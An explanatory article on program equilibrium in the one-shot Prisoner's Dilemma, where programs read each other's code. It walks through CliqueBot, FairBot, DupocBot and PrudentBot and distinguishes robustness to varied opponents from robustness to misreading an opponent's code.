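# Cooperating with varied opponents and cooperating despite misreading them: two kinds of robustness in program equilibrium

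## How can a program cooperate by reading its opponent?

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which players submit computer programs that choose their actions for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Cooperation can then be stable in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which standard game theory rules out for players who choose directly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that the model could describe interactions between AI agents or their designers, as well as smart contracts and institutions with transparent rules.

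### The dilemma and its payoffs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 4.

Oesterheld has a simpler description of the same game in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: a player can raise its own payoff by 1, which is defection, or raise the other player's payoff by 3, which is cooperation. A formula follows directly. Let x be the probability that a player cooperates and y the probability that the opponent does. The player gains 1 whenever it defects, which happens with probability 1 − x, and receives 3 whenever the opponent cooperates. Its expected payoff is

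(1 − x) + 3y = 1 + 3y − x.

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives back the four payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. The formula has no xy term, so the payoff depends only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether they tend to cooperate on the same occasions.

A player controls only x. Changing x from 0 to 1 lowers the player's payoff by exactly 1 whatever y is, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1.

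### Choosing programs instead of actions

A program game keeps these payoffs, but each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. A computer runs each program with the other player's code as input. The programs' outputs are the players' actions, which determine the payoffs.

When program p reads program q, it outputs an action, written p(q). Players who submit p and q therefore play p(q) and q(p). A program equilibrium is a pair (p, q) in which neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the available moves are programs.

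The players still move simultaneously, and neither has seen the other's program when writing its own. The programs read each other only after both players have committed. But a player who replaces p with another program also changes the text that q reads, so q may act differently. The dominance argument no longer applies, because it held y fixed while x varied, and in a program game y can depend on which program the player submits.

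Some programs ignore their input, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. If both players submit DefectBot, that is still a program equilibrium, since neither player can make the other's DefectBot cooperate by submitting a different program. Reading code therefore allows stable cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that for every Nash equilibrium in unrandomised actions, the pair of programs that play those actions without reading their opponent is an equilibrium of the program game.

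### CliqueBot, line by line

The simplest program that achieves cooperation has three lines.

```
1  if the opponent's code is identical to this code:
2      return Cooperate
3  return Defect
```

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. Oesterheld calls it "Cooperate with Copies".

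Line 1 compares the two programs as text. It does not run the opponent or try to predict what it will do, so it always finishes. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz connects this comparison with John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

A program cannot contain a complete copy of itself for the comparison in line 1, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solves this with a program that consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's first part matches the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. Any opponent that passes both checks is a copy. Howard's appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC. Later authors often skip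 the construction and assume that every program has access to its own code.

Suppose the second player has submitted CliqueBot. If the first player submits CliqueBot too, the texts match, line 2 runs in both programs, and each player gets 3. If the first player submits any other program, the second player's program reaches line 3 and defects. Then y = 0, and by the formula the first player gets 1 − x, which is at most 1, so every deviation loses at least 2.

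To get the payoff of 4, the first player would need a program that defects against CliqueBot while CliqueBot cooperates. No such program exists, because CliqueBot cooperates only with programs that have its exact text, and any such program also cooperates with CliqueBot. The same reasoning applies to the second player, so (CliqueBot, CliqueBot) is a program equilibrium.

The table below, worked out from the definitions, shows each row program's payoff against each column program.

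| | CliqueBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 4 | 1 |

CliqueBot never gets 0, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable too, since it never cooperates, but CooperateBot is not. CliqueBot's advantage over DefectBot is that it gets 3 against a copy of itself. Howard illustrates this advantage with ten programs, five that recognise themselves and five that always defect, each playing every other once. With Howard's payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 2, each self-recognising program scores 13 points and each defector 9. If mutual cooperation is worth 3, the scores are 17 and 9, since each self-recognising program gets 3 points against each of its four copies and 1 against each of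 the five defectors.

### What else can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz also used the text comparison to prove a folk theorem, named after similar theorems about repeated games. Under this theorem, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. First, the players must be able to produce the payoffs through some choice of actions, randomising independently if at all. Second, each player must get at least its minimax payoff, which is the most it could secure if all the other players tried to minimise its payoff.

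The proof generalises CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which contains the agreed actions and a punishment for each player. If every text matches, the programs carry out the agreement. If one player's text differs, the other programs inflict that player's punishment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply to that earns 1. So the second test requires 1 + 3y − x ≥ 1 for one player and 1 + 3x − y ≥ 1 for the other. These simplify to x ≤ 3y and y ≤ 3x, so neither player may cooperate more than three times as often as the other. Many outcomes meet this condition. In an equilibrium Oesterheld describes in the interview, one player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other always cooperates, which by the formula pays them 3.4 and 1.8. The player who gets 1.8 can't do better by submitting a different program, because the opponent would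 then always defect and the payoff would be at most 1. It is not an equilibrium for one player to always cooperate while the other always defects, because the cooperator would get 0 and could guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

Under the theorem, mutual cooperation is one of very many stable outcomes, alongside mutual defection and a range of unequal bargains, so the theorem does not predict that both programs will cooperate.

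Tennenholtz named the concept, but others had already found the self-recognising program. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard reached the same result independently, learned of McAfee's paper just as the 1988 article was going to print, and added a note saying so. Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea again in 1998, and Oesterheld credits both Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with a folk theorem for it.

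### An extra space

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so it defects even when the difference is trivial. Suppose that two programmers both submit CliqueBot, but one leaves an extra space at the end of a line. Both programs detect the difference and defect, so both players get 1, though they meant to cooperate and wrote the same rule. In the interview, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". These programs also defect on each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a similar example, in which the programs differ only by a comment, which has no effect on what the code does.

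The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their own payoff from 1 to 3 by submitting the other's version. But if both switch at once, they exchange texts and still do not match. They need to agree on one exact text in advance. People who can talk beforehand might manage this for a three-line program, but it is much harder for people who write long programs separately, perhaps years apart.

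Howard had already remarked that a population of such programs would split into types whose members cooperate with each other but defect against other types over tiny differences. Cooper and colleagues call such equilibria "extremely fragile".

Filan points out in the interview that CliqueBot and the reworded version behave differently, because each has a different text to recognise. CliqueBot cooperates with CliqueBot and defects on the reworded version, while the reworded version does the reverse. A program that ignored wording and looked only at behaviour would still find a difference between them.

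Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable source codes instead of a single one, but they think this is a poor fix. Whoever writes the list must include only programs that will cooperate back, so they have to do all the reasoning about which programs to trust outside the program, before the game. The program also still defects against any variant that nobody thought to list.

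Howard suggests comparing only the part of the opponent's code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then recognise each other even if they differ in everything else they do. This helps with large programs, but the compared part must still match exactly.

Loosening the comparison further carries a risk, which Howard likens to the green-beard effect in biology. In that effect, a gene produces both a visible label and a tendency to help others who carry the label. A mutant with the label but without the helpfulness can exploit the rest. CliqueBot can't be exploited this way because the label it checks is the entire program, including the part that decides whether to cooperate. The same check also makes it picky about which programs it cooperates with.

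### Running the opponent

If wording is the problem, the obvious repair is to ignore it and find out what the opponent does. A program can run the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and copy the answer:

```
1  return opponent(this program)
```

This naive simulator cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Extra spaces and comments in the opponent's code don't affect its choice. A player facing it has good reason to cooperate, because the simulator copies whatever action that player's program takes. This works as long as only one player uses the simulator and the other uses a program that does not simulate.

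If both players use this program, the computation never halts. To choose an action, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. No run can return an answer until the run inside it does, and there is no innermost run. Requiring only that each program's action match the other's would not determine an answer either, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet that requirement.

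The definition of a program game has to exclude such pairs or specify what happens to them. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program stops. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that halt on one another. Oesterheld also allows for a rule that assigns a default action, such as defection, to a program that fails to halt. If the default is defection, two naive simulators would get 1 each, the same as two DefectBots.

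Adding a time limit does not solve the problem either. Howard considers a program that simulates its opponent for at most N steps and defects if it has no answer by then. When this program plays a copy of itself, the simulated copy would have to finish within N steps. It cannot, because it runs the same computation as the program simulating it, and a computation cannot contain a complete run of itself plus extra steps. Both programs therefore reach the limit and defect. If the default is changed to cooperation, copies cooperate with each other, but an opponent can exploit the program by wasting N steps and then defecting, for a payoff of 4.

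Two later programs escape the loop. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent. DupocBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, instead of running it.

So far, every program has received its opponent's exact code, but in practice it may read that code incompletely or incorrectly. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability distribution over the codes the opponent might have submitted, as might happen with an AI model that outsiders can query but not inspect. Even one misread character can make CliqueBot defect against a copy of itself. Suppose both players submit the same CliqueBot text, but one program receives the other's code with an extra space added by mistake. That program defects and gets 4, while the other reads correctly, cooperates and gets 0. If the extra space had really been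 in the submitted code, both programs would have defected and each would have gotten 1. The program that receives the extra space can't tell these cases apart, because it receives the same text in both. This raises the questions of how a program should treat opponents that really are written differently and how it should treat opponents it has misread.

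## What are the two kinds of robustness?

A program is robust to opponent diversity if it cooperates with many different cooperative programs when every program receives its opponent's exact code. A program is robust to observation error if it can keep cooperating with a given opponent, and that cooperation remains an equilibrium, when either program may misread the other.

### Varying the opponent

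Let K be a set of programs. A program p is robust to opponent diversity over K if p(q) and q(p) are both "cooperate" for every q in K. CooperateBot cooperates with every program, but it isn't robust over any K that contains DefectBot or CliqueBot, because they don't cooperate with it.

There is no standard list of cooperative programs to use as K. Comparing the largest possible K for each of two programs does not always show which is more robust, because neither set may contain the other. CliqueBot's largest K contains only CliqueBot itself. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with many programs, but its K does not include CliqueBot. Preferring FairBot therefore requires a judgement about which programs people are likely to submit.

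A mutually cooperative set is a set of programs in which every pair cooperates when both read each other correctly, including each program paired with its own copy. CooperateBot and the ε-grounded FairBot form such a set, but adding CliqueBot would make it no longer mutually cooperative. CliqueBot alone and the reworded CliqueBot alone are each mutually cooperative sets, but the two together are not, so mutually cooperative sets can't always be merged. The compatibility theorem in Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a less trivial example of a mutually cooperative set, with four programs of quite different design, including the ε-grounded FairBot and DupocBot.

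### Passing the code through a channel

We define observation error by keeping the opponent fixed and passing each player's submitted code through a channel N, which may be random, before the other program reads it. Programs p and q then receive N(q) and N(p), so their actions are p(N(q)) and q(N(p)). If N always returns the code unchanged, this is the ordinary program game.

The payoff formula still applies. Let x be the probability that p(N(q)) is "cooperate" and y the probability that q(N(p)) is. The first player's expected payoff is 1 + 3y − x, whether or not the two programs' misreadings are correlated.

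Two rates describe how accurately a program reads its opponent. The false alarm rate, a, is the chance that it reads a cooperative program as uncooperative. The miss rate, m, is the chance that it reads an uncooperative program as cooperative. CliqueBot's action follows from its reading, so it defects against a copy with probability a and cooperates with a different program with probability m. Both rates depend on the reader as well as the channel. For example, an added space causes a false alarm in CliqueBot but doesn't affect a program that runs the code it receives.

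The closest published model is the "transparency map" τ of Duclaux and colleagues, in which each program receives τ(q) as input instead of q. τ(q) is a probability distribution over programs, so it represents uncertainty explicitly, whereas N(q) is a single text that may be wrong without any sign of it. Duclaux and colleagues also give a way to adapt a program to such distributions. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents that the original program would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. A program that received N(q) could do something similar if it also had information about how N errs and which programs people tend to submit.

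### Frequent cooperation and stable cooperation

How often two programs cooperate is a separate question from whether they form an equilibrium, and both questions arise for each kind of robustness.

| | How often do they cooperate? | Is the pair an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent diversity | For which q in K are p(q) and q(p) both "cooperate"? | For each such q, could either player gain by submitting another program, which the opponent would read correctly? |
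| Observation error | How likely is it that p(N(q)) is "cooperate", and that q(N(p)) is? | Could either player gain by submitting another program, which would also pass through N? |

CooperateBot and the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperate with each other, but they aren't an equilibrium. The player facing CooperateBot can switch to DefectBot and earn 4 instead of 3.

Misreading can give the two questions different answers, in either direction. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, the false alarm rate is 0.1, and neither program ever mistakes a different text for its own. Each program then cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and by the payoff formula each player earns 1 + 2.7 − 0.9 = 2.8. If a player submits any other text, the opponent's program always defects and that player earns at most 1. So the pair is still an equilibrium, even though cooperation sometimes fails.

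Now suppose there are no false alarms, but CliqueBot mistakes DefectBot for a copy of itself 80 per cent of the time. The two CliqueBots cooperate every time and earn 3 each. But a player who switches to DefectBot earns 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 on average, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. Someone who watched only the two CliqueBots would not see this problem.

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) describes a well-known case in which tiny errors destroy an equilibrium. One player moves first, and the other observes that move before replying. Even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. The usual explanation is that a second player who is sure what the first will do attributes any surprising observation to noise and replies as planned, so the first player can change the move without changing the reply. This argument doesn't apply to CliqueBot, because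 its code makes it defect on every mismatch, regardless of whether noise was the likely cause.

### Random errors, coarse readings and disguises

Misreading takes at least three forms. In random misreading, N alters the code by chance, whatever the players intended. For example, one program in a hundred might have an extra space added before the reader sees it. If the errors are independent, the reader can reduce them by reading the program several times and comparing the results.

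In coarse reading, N's output is true but incomplete. Suppose N passes on only CliqueBot's first line, which compares the two codes. Another program could have the same first line and then defect whether or not the codes match. However many times the reader reads that line, both programs look the same, so it has to treat them alike. If it treats both as cooperative, it never raises a false alarm about CliqueBot but always misses the defector. If it treats both as uncooperative, its false alarm rate is 1 and its miss rate is 0.

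Duclaux and colleagues expect coarse reading to be common in practice. Their examples include AI models that outsiders can only query and agents that know only that they belong to the same model family. They also mention an earlier setting in which each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are.

A disguise is a program written to be misread. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls a tournament from about 2014 in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. The programs that misread it had received its code intact but judged it by one word. The channel can include this judgment if N(q) stands for the information about q that the reader's check retains.

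When an opponent disguises its program, it chooses how hard the program is to read. Suppose a reader misses only 1 per cent of the defecting programs that people ordinarily write, but always misses one particular defecting program. Against an opponent who can find that program, the reader's miss rate is 100 per cent.

Coarse reading makes such programs easier to find. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where the reader sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The opponent can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others, an example of what they call an undetectable deviation. They conclude that testing can deter this only if programs can't distinguish the real interaction from a test.

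Misreading also differs from a slip in carrying out the chosen action. In a slip, p receives q's exact code and chooses to cooperate, but the machine plays "defect". The two errors can produce the same results in a single match. If slips turn cooperation into defection 10 per cent of the time, two CliqueBots that read perfectly earn 2.8 each, as they did with false alarms. But only a slip can make CooperateBot defect, because misreading doesn't affect programs that ignore their input. Disguise also can't change how often slips happen, because they don't depend on the opponent's code.

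*It's the thought that counts* (2015) reports an experiment on slips in repeated games, where noise sometimes changed the action a subject had chosen. When subjects could see what their partners had intended, they cooperated about as much as in games without noise, and most of them responded only to the intentions. A program that reads its opponent's code correctly already has this kind of information, because the code shows which action the opponent will choose. Misreading damages that information, so it needs a different remedy.

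### Errors inside a simulation

CliqueBot reads its opponent once and acts. A program that simulates its opponent, or proves things about it, also has to assume something about how the opponent reads it. Suppose p receives the text r = N(q) and runs it. Since r needs p's code as input, p can supply that code exactly, which gives r(p), or through the channel, which gives r(N(p)).

Under error in play only, the real programs can each misread once, but the opponents they simulate or reason about read correctly. This fits a file that gets corrupted on its way from one player to the other, because program p still has a clean copy of its own code to give the simulation. Under error at every reading, the simulated opponents can misread too, and so can any opponents that they simulate in turn. This fits a fault in the reading process itself, because if a program's comparison routine sometimes gives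 the wrong answer, so will a faithful simulation of that program.

Whether errors occur only in play or at every reading can make a large difference. Suppose each reading subject to error is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If errors occur only in play, a program reads its opponent once and is right 99 per cent of the time. If they can occur at every reading, a program whose action depends on 100 nested readings gets them all right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Longer chains are therefore more likely to contain an error, though some errors may do no harm.

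The choice changes what a program that searches for proofs has to prove. If errors occur only in play, it must prove that q cooperates when q receives p's exact code. If errors occur at every reading, it must prove that q cooperates when q receives N(p), and that statement may be true on some occasions and false on others.

Duclaux and colleagues in effect assume error in play only when they adapt DupocBot to partial information. For each program it might be facing, the adapted DupocBot looks for a proof that this program would cooperate if it had perfect information about its opponent. They point out that the adapted version is no longer unexploitable, because the real opponent may not be among the programs it considered. Even if the real opponent is one of them, the proof doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate, because the proof covers only what it would do with perfect information, and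 in the match it too has only partial information.

### What "robust" has meant so far

In the 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that "robust" describes an intuition here, not a solution concept like Nash equilibrium, which is a formal test that a pair of programs either passes or fails. When he and his co-authors presented the work of Cooper and colleagues at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that nobody had formalised the idea. Oesterheld suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding which departures count as harmless. If an opponent cooperates 95 per cent of the time instead of always, it isn't clear how much to punish it, and the answer probably depends on the game.

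Filan proposes two goals in the same conversation. The first, working well with a broad range of programs, is robustness to opponent diversity. The second, failing mildly when things go wrong, differs from robustness to observation error, because a program can also fail badly against an opponent it has read perfectly, as CliqueBot does against a reworded version of itself.

Oesterheld's papers use "robust" to mean able to cooperate with varied opponents. Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, introduces the ε-grounded FairBot as a more robust alternative to the "fragile" equilibrium of exact copies. Oesterheld's 2022 note concludes, more specifically, that the programs it covers are robust to details of syntax and to the other player's approach to cooperation. Those programs have exact access to each other's code, so the conclusion does not extend to misreading.

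Robustness has formal definitions elsewhere in game theory. Chassang and Takahashi (2009), for example, define it for repeated games as robustness to incomplete information, and work out which payoffs robust equilibria can produce in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Observations on Cooperation*, treat varied opponents and errors as separate kinds of noise in one model. Members of a large population meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each sees a few of the partner's past actions. A small share of agents follow arbitrary strategies that need not serve their own interests. Separately, agents sometimes take an action by mistake. These mistakes can also represent observation errors, because agents see past actions, and an accidental defection looks the same as cooperation misreported as defection. In a program game, action mistakes and observation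 errors are not interchangeable, because programs read each other's code.

The published version, *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), has a parameter for the share of agents committed to fixed strategies. An extension adds a second parameter for the chance of error in each observed action. The committed agents may include defectors, so they represent varied opponents.

Full cooperation is always a possible equilibrium without committed agents, but with even a tiny share of them, cooperation fails whenever a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. This happens because a past defection is now evidence of how the partner is likely to act. The results still hold when observation errors make up most of the noise, but only if some committed agents remain.

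Heller and Mohlin also define separate tests for the two kinds of noise. "Strict perfection" requires an outcome to survive whichever committed strategies are present. "Robustness" requires it to survive small changes in the signals that agents observe. All the equilibria they construct satisfy robustness, and most also satisfy strict perfection.

The game with payoffs 1 + 3y − x falls on the border between Heller and Mohlin's main cases, because defecting gains a player 1 whatever the opponent does. They find that many strategies can support cooperation in equilibrium there. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it outperforms any small group that switches to another one. None of these strategies meets that condition, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to defect.

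## How do programs cooperate with opponents unlike themselves?

A program that bases its choice on what its opponent will do, rather than on how the opponent's code is written, has to avoid the endless loop that occurs when two programs naively simulate each other. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this loop by using a little randomness, and DupocBot avoids it by using a theorem from logic.

### A small chance of cooperating outright

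The ε-grounded FairBot adds two lines to the naive simulator:

```
1  with probability ε:
2      return Cooperate
3  return opponent(this program)
```

Any run of this program, including a simulated one, has a chance ε of stopping at line 2 without running the opponent at all.

Suppose both players submit it. The first player's program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates the second player's program, which does the same with the first player's, and so on. The chain goes on for more than n simulations only if none of the first n + 1 runs stops at once, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. This probability approaches 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1.

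S is the average number of simulations in the chain. With probability 1 − ε, the program starts a simulation, which leads to S more on average, so S = (1 − ε)(1 + S) and therefore S = (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.01, a program runs 99 simulations on average before it acts.

The innermost run in the chain stops at line 2 and returns "cooperate", and each run around it copies that answer, up to the real one. The two players' programs use separate random numbers and may stop at different depths, but both always cooperate, so each player earns 3.

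The idea circulated on internet forums before Oesterheld published it in 2018, and a forum comment from 2013 contained a version that a computer could run. An idealised variant called NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, which it gets from an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs do. If two NicerBots each cooperate with probability z, then z = ε + (1 − ε)z. For any positive ε, however small, the only solution is z = 1, so both always cooperate. With ε = 0, as in the naive simulator, the equation becomes z = z, which any probability satisfies.

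### Why ε must not exceed 2/3

Cooperation is an equilibrium only if FairBot's opponent has no reason to defect. Suppose the second player has submitted FairBot, and the first player is considering a program that cooperates with FairBot with probability x. FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated run of that program, so y = ε + (1 − ε)x. The first player's payoff, 1 + 3y − x, becomes

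1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

If ε is below 2/3, the first player's payoff rises with x, so it does best by cooperating every time, which earns 3. At exactly 2/3, every program earns 3. Above 2/3, FairBot cooperates so often regardless of its opponent that defecting earns more than cooperating. If ε is 0.9, for example, DefectBot earns 3.7.

Oesterheld states the result for two FairBots with different values of ε. Both values must be at most 2/3, and at most one can be 0. A naive simulator, which has ε = 0, can therefore cooperate in equilibrium with an ε-grounded FairBot, but not with a copy of itself.

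The calculation uses the same x for the simulation and the real match because the opponent receives FairBot's code as input in both, and so can't tell which one it is in. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that instead runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. This takes far fewer simulations, but an opponent can recognise CooperateBot, cooperate with it and then defect in the real match.

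FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike CliqueBot. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε, which leaves it with 1 − ε and gives DefectBot 1 + 3ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer, as the formulas above show:

| ε | Average simulations against a copy | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
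| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |

Filan finds the long chains wasteful, since the programs go back and forth without producing any new information. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the answer without running every step. But long chains can also prevent cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. If simulating FairBot takes longer than that, BudgetBot defects, even though it would have copied FairBot's cooperation had the simulation finished in time.

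### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

FairBot resembles tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld generalises the resemblance to other two-player games. Take any strategy that has an opening move and afterwards reacts only to the opponent's last move. The corresponding program is:

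```
1  with probability ε:
2      return the strategy's opening move
3  action = opponent(this program)
4  return the strategy's reply to action
```

Oesterheld calls this the ε-grounded πBot, where π stands for the strategy. When two of these programs play each other, their chain of simulations works like an imaginary repeated game. The innermost run makes the opening move, each enclosing run replies to the one inside it, and the outermost run chooses the real action, which is the last move of a game that has probability ε of ending after each round.

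The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player does. For example, tit for tat and a constant defector earn the same average payoffs against each other as FairBot and DefectBot do in the one-shot game. If each round is weighted by the chance that it is the last, the first round has weight ε and all later rounds together have weight 1 − ε. Tit for tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an average of 1 − ε. The defector earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an average of 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

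The construction can't handle strategies that depend on more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, depends on the whole history. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last moves. A program that imitated it would have to simulate both players, so each run would start 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, so the runs can multiply without end. The same happens in a game with three players, where each program has two opponents to simulate.

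Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared list of random numbers. Each run reads the first number on its list and stops if that number is below ε. Otherwise it deletes the number and passes the rest of the list to every simulation it starts. All the branches therefore stop at the same depth, where they reach the first number below ε. When all the players share the list, these programs achieve the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which no simulation-based program can do without a shared list.

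The drawback is that players must now coordinate. Filan objects that the world has many public sources of randomness, and players might not pick the same one. Oesterheld agrees that some of the results depend on every player using the same source and the same ε, though the programs still halt if their values of ε differ slightly. The original FairBot needs no such agreement, so two players can choose ε separately.

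### Searching for a proof

DupocBot's name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
1  if there is a proof that opponent(this program) = Cooperate:
2      return Cooperate
3  return Defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Code can be written as a number, so a claim about what a program outputs can be written as a claim in arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues trace the program to a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong and credit the first proof that it cooperates with itself to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

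DupocBot defects against DefectBot, because no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, and cooperates with CooperateBot, because a proof is easy to find. It also cooperates with a copy of itself. This is much less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that both searches must fail. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted defection.

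The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that for any statement P, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can already prove. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove the conditional for every statement. If Peano arithmetic could do that, however, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

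Barasz and colleagues give a version of the cooperation proof that works even if the two DupocBots have different code. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts by working through the code.
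2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B".
4. The first program's search therefore finds a proof of B, the second program's search finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

Critch and colleagues explain where the proof in step 3 comes from. Let C mean "both programs cooperate". Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then C". Suppose Ψ is provable. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it can prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this yields a proof of C, and by step 2 a proof of C makes C true. So if Ψ is provable, C is true. That is what Ψ states, so the argument has proved Ψ. Since Ψ is provable, C follows. The proof refers to itself only once, so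 it avoids the loop that a simulation would have to follow.

Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. DupocBot therefore cannot prove that a program that sometimes defects will cooperate, so y = 0 and the player who submits that program earns at most 1. A program that always cooperates earns at most 3.

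It matters that DupocBot looks for a proof of cooperation rather than defection. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DupocBot. The argument that two DupocBots cooperate also applies with the two actions swapped, so each CUPOD finds a proof that the other defects.

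### Proofs of limited length

No algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof, so no computer could run DupocBot as written above. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch solves this by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, the program finds no proof and defects, even against a copy of itself. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

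Critch's result also covers programs that differ. It applies to any program that cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within its length limit, provided that limit is larger for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate if both of their values of k exceed a threshold that depends on the two designs. The values can differ, and the programs can be written in different programming languages. The result is therefore robust to opponent diversity across a whole class of programs, whereas most results in the area concern particular pairs.

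Searching for a proof through every string of characters in alphabetical order would take time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't depend on the search order. A program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second against a copy of itself. This shortcut helps less the more the opponent's code differs from what the programmer expected.

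### CIMCIC and PrudentBot

Two variants of DupocBot search for different proofs. One of them, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), was introduced by Critch and colleagues. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against an exact copy, the proof is trivial because both halves of the conditional are the same statement. CIMCIC is also unexploitable because it cooperates only after finding such a proof.

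Barasz and colleagues see DupocBot's main fault as cooperating with CooperateBot when it could defect and earn 4. Their PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects against it. DupocBot meets both conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with it.

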